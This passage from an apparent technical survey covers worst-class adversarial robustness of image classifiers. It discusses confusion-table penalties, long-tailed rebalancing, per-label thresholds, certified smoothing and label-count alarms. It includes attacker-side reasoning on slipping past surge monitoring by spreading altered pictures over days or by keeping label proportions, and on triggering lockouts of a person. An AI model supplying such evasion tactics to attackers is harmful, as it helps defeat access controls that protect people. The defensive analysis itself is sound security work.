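After two extra passes through the training data, one CIFAR-10 network's accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 23.2% to 36.3% on its worst class and from 52.5% to 53.5% on average. On a network that started out stronger, worst-class accuracy rose from 25.8% to 37.0%, but average accuracy fell from 56.2% to 54.7%.

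The penalty is meant for weak source classes, but it should also penalise sinks, because swapping the error table's rows and columns leaves its spectral norm unchanged. For the three four-class tables used earlier, the norm is 0.40 both when neighbours swap errors and when errors flow one way, and 0.59 when "cat" is a sink. The published error table looks more even after training, but it appears only as a coloured chart.

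Jin, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Principal Eigenvalue Regularization for Improved Worst-Class Certified Robustness of Smoothed Classifiers*, use a closely related penalty based on the table's largest eigenvalue instead. This penalty would not detect the sink, because the errors in every row add up to 0.40, which makes the largest eigenvalue 0.40 for all three tables.

### Confusion-Geometry Rebalancing

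Zhao, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Confusion-Geometry Rebalancing for Long-Tailed Adversarial Training*, use the error table during training to reduce the flow of attacked pictures from rare classes into common ones. Every ten passes through the data, the method does the following:

1. Attack a monitoring split, which is a subset of the training pictures, and count how many pictures of class $i$ receive the label $j$.
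2. Score each source class by its error rate and by how far its accuracy falls below the average. Smooth the scores over time.
3. Give high-scoring classes more weight in the loss, and penalise differences between their clean and attacked predictions more strongly.
4. Score each source–target pair by multiplying the share of $i$ labelled $j$, the closeness of the two classes in the network's features, and $\sqrt{n_j/n_{\max}}$, where $n_j$ is the number of training pictures of $j$ and $n_{\max}$ is the number in the most common class.
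5. Keep the top three targets for each source, and add a penalty whenever a target's logit comes too close to the true class's.

Steps 2 and 3 correct only rows, because both parts of the score depend on the class's accuracy under attack. Steps 4 and 5 correct single cells. No step adds up a column, but if many rare classes lose pictures to the same common class, the penalties on those cells all act to reduce that column's total. A rare class that became a sink would be penalized much less. If it had a fiftieth as many pictures as the most common class, an equal flow into it would count only a seventh as much.

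The group tested the method on a version of CIFAR-10 whose most common class had 50 times as many training pictures as its rarest. The test set was balanced, so the accuracy of the two most common classes follows from the published averages and appears in the last column. All figures are for PGD-20:

| Training | All classes | Eight rarer classes | Two most common |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD adversarial training | 26.3% | 13.2% | 78.6% |
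| The same with rebalancing | 35.3% | 27.9% | 64.8% |
| Rebalanced TRADES without the penalty on pairs | 35.4% | 24.6% | 78.6% |
| Rebalanced TRADES with it | 34.9% | 27.1% | 66.4% |

The penalty on pairs raised accuracy on the rare classes by 2.5 points but lowered it on the common ones by about 12. Over the whole test set, the model classified 196 more pictures of rare classes correctly and 245 fewer of common ones. Moving the common classes' boundaries inward should have this effect, as in the five-class example. The published results include no column totals after training, so they don't show which labels the newly misclassified pictures received.

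The improvement over plain adversarial training is large, but RoBal, a 2021 method, had already reached 26.7% on the rare classes in the same test. Zhao and colleagues got their best result by adding rebalancing to a stronger base method, which raised the score on the rare classes from 17.8% to 36.4%.

The monitoring split may also be a poor guide to which classes are weak on new pictures. Jin and colleagues found that two earlier methods, which reweight classes by their training errors, increased the mismatch between the classes that are weak in training and those that are weak on new pictures. Monitoring on a separate set of pictures would avoid some of this problem, but rare classes have few pictures to spare.

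### Stricter rules for a privileged label

*GF-Score* (2026) lists the main methods for evening out robustness between classes and notes that they are all applied during training. An operator who can't retrain the network can still change what happens after a prediction.

The simplest change is a higher threshold for one label. Take the lamb from the section on impersonation, whose similarity scores with strangers have a mean of 0.04 and a standard deviation of 0.08. Suppose that the lamb's own new pictures score 0.60 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.12:

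| Threshold | Accidental matches | Success of an attack that adds 0.28 | Lamb refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.058% | 60% | 0.6% |
| 0.34 | 0.009% | 40% | 1.5% |
| 0.51 | Almost none | 0.9% | 23% |

Raising the threshold to 0.34 makes the lamb as safe as an average person and has little downside. But a threshold high enough to stop the attack locks the lamb out nearly a quarter of the time. An attacker who can add more than 0.28 would still get past that threshold, as some of the eyeglass attacks got past theirs.

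A second network is a weak second check if the same altered picture fools both. Attacks prepared on CLIP made each of five networks output "bicycle" at least 85% of the time. If the test pictures were the same for all five, at least 70% of them fooled any given pair. A second network would stop more attacks aimed at "road", which was hard to reach. It therefore helps least with the labels that are easiest to reach, and a PIN, a card or a guard would be a better choice for those. Each extra check also turns away some rightful users. Two checks that each refuse 2% of them can refuse up to 4% together.

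The smoothed classifier of Xin and colleagues abstains when it can't prove any safe distance for a picture. An operator could set a stricter rule and grant access only if the privileged label provably stays the same under every change within the attacker's budget. This would keep out anyone who starts from a picture with another label and stays within the budget, apart from a small statistical risk of error in the proof. It wouldn't stop larger changes, or outsiders whose unaltered pictures already get the privileged label.

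On CIFAR-10, the basic smoothed network could prove only 22.3% of cats safe against changes of up to 0.5 in Euclidean length, a limit equivalent to a typical change of 2.3 brightness steps per colour value. An access check that admitted only cats proven safe would have refused the other 77.7%. Training that guards cats raised the proven share to 54.8%, but a network given this kind of training labelled 44.3% of unaltered dogs as cats.

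### Watching for a surge

An operator can also count how often the system assigns each label. Suppose it labels 10,000 pictures a day and one label normally gets 1% of them. That label's daily count is about 100, with a standard deviation of 10, so an alarm set at 130 would rarely go off by chance. With 100 such labels, however, chance alone would cause more than one false alarm a week, so it makes sense to watch only the labels where a wrong classification would do harm.

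An attacker can usually avoid setting off the alarm by spreading the pictures over many days. Ten extra pictures a day would set it off on only about 2% of days. Over 30 days, though, the 300 extra pictures would put the monthly count more than five standard deviations above normal, so a second alarm with a longer window would catch them if normal use is steady enough.

An attacker who knows about the monitoring could also choose targets that keep the labels in their usual proportions, as in the attack on spoken commands described earlier. This hides the attack but limits what it can gain, because only 1% of the altered pictures could then get the monitored label. Someone who needs to get through a door only once causes no surge, so counting failed attempts is more useful against that attacker.

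A harmless sink class can help the defender notice an attack. VGG16 labelled 93% of pictures "brain coral" when one universal perturbation was added to them. If 1% of incoming pictures carried that perturbation, the label's share would rise from about 0.1% to 1%, an easily noticed tenfold increase. Training the model to remove the sink would also remove this warning sign.

An attacker can exploit the alarm to lock someone out. If the operator suspends a person's access whenever predictions of that person's label surge, the attacker can trigger a suspension by sending enough pictures that the system mistakes for that person. This takes less effort when the label is easier to reach.
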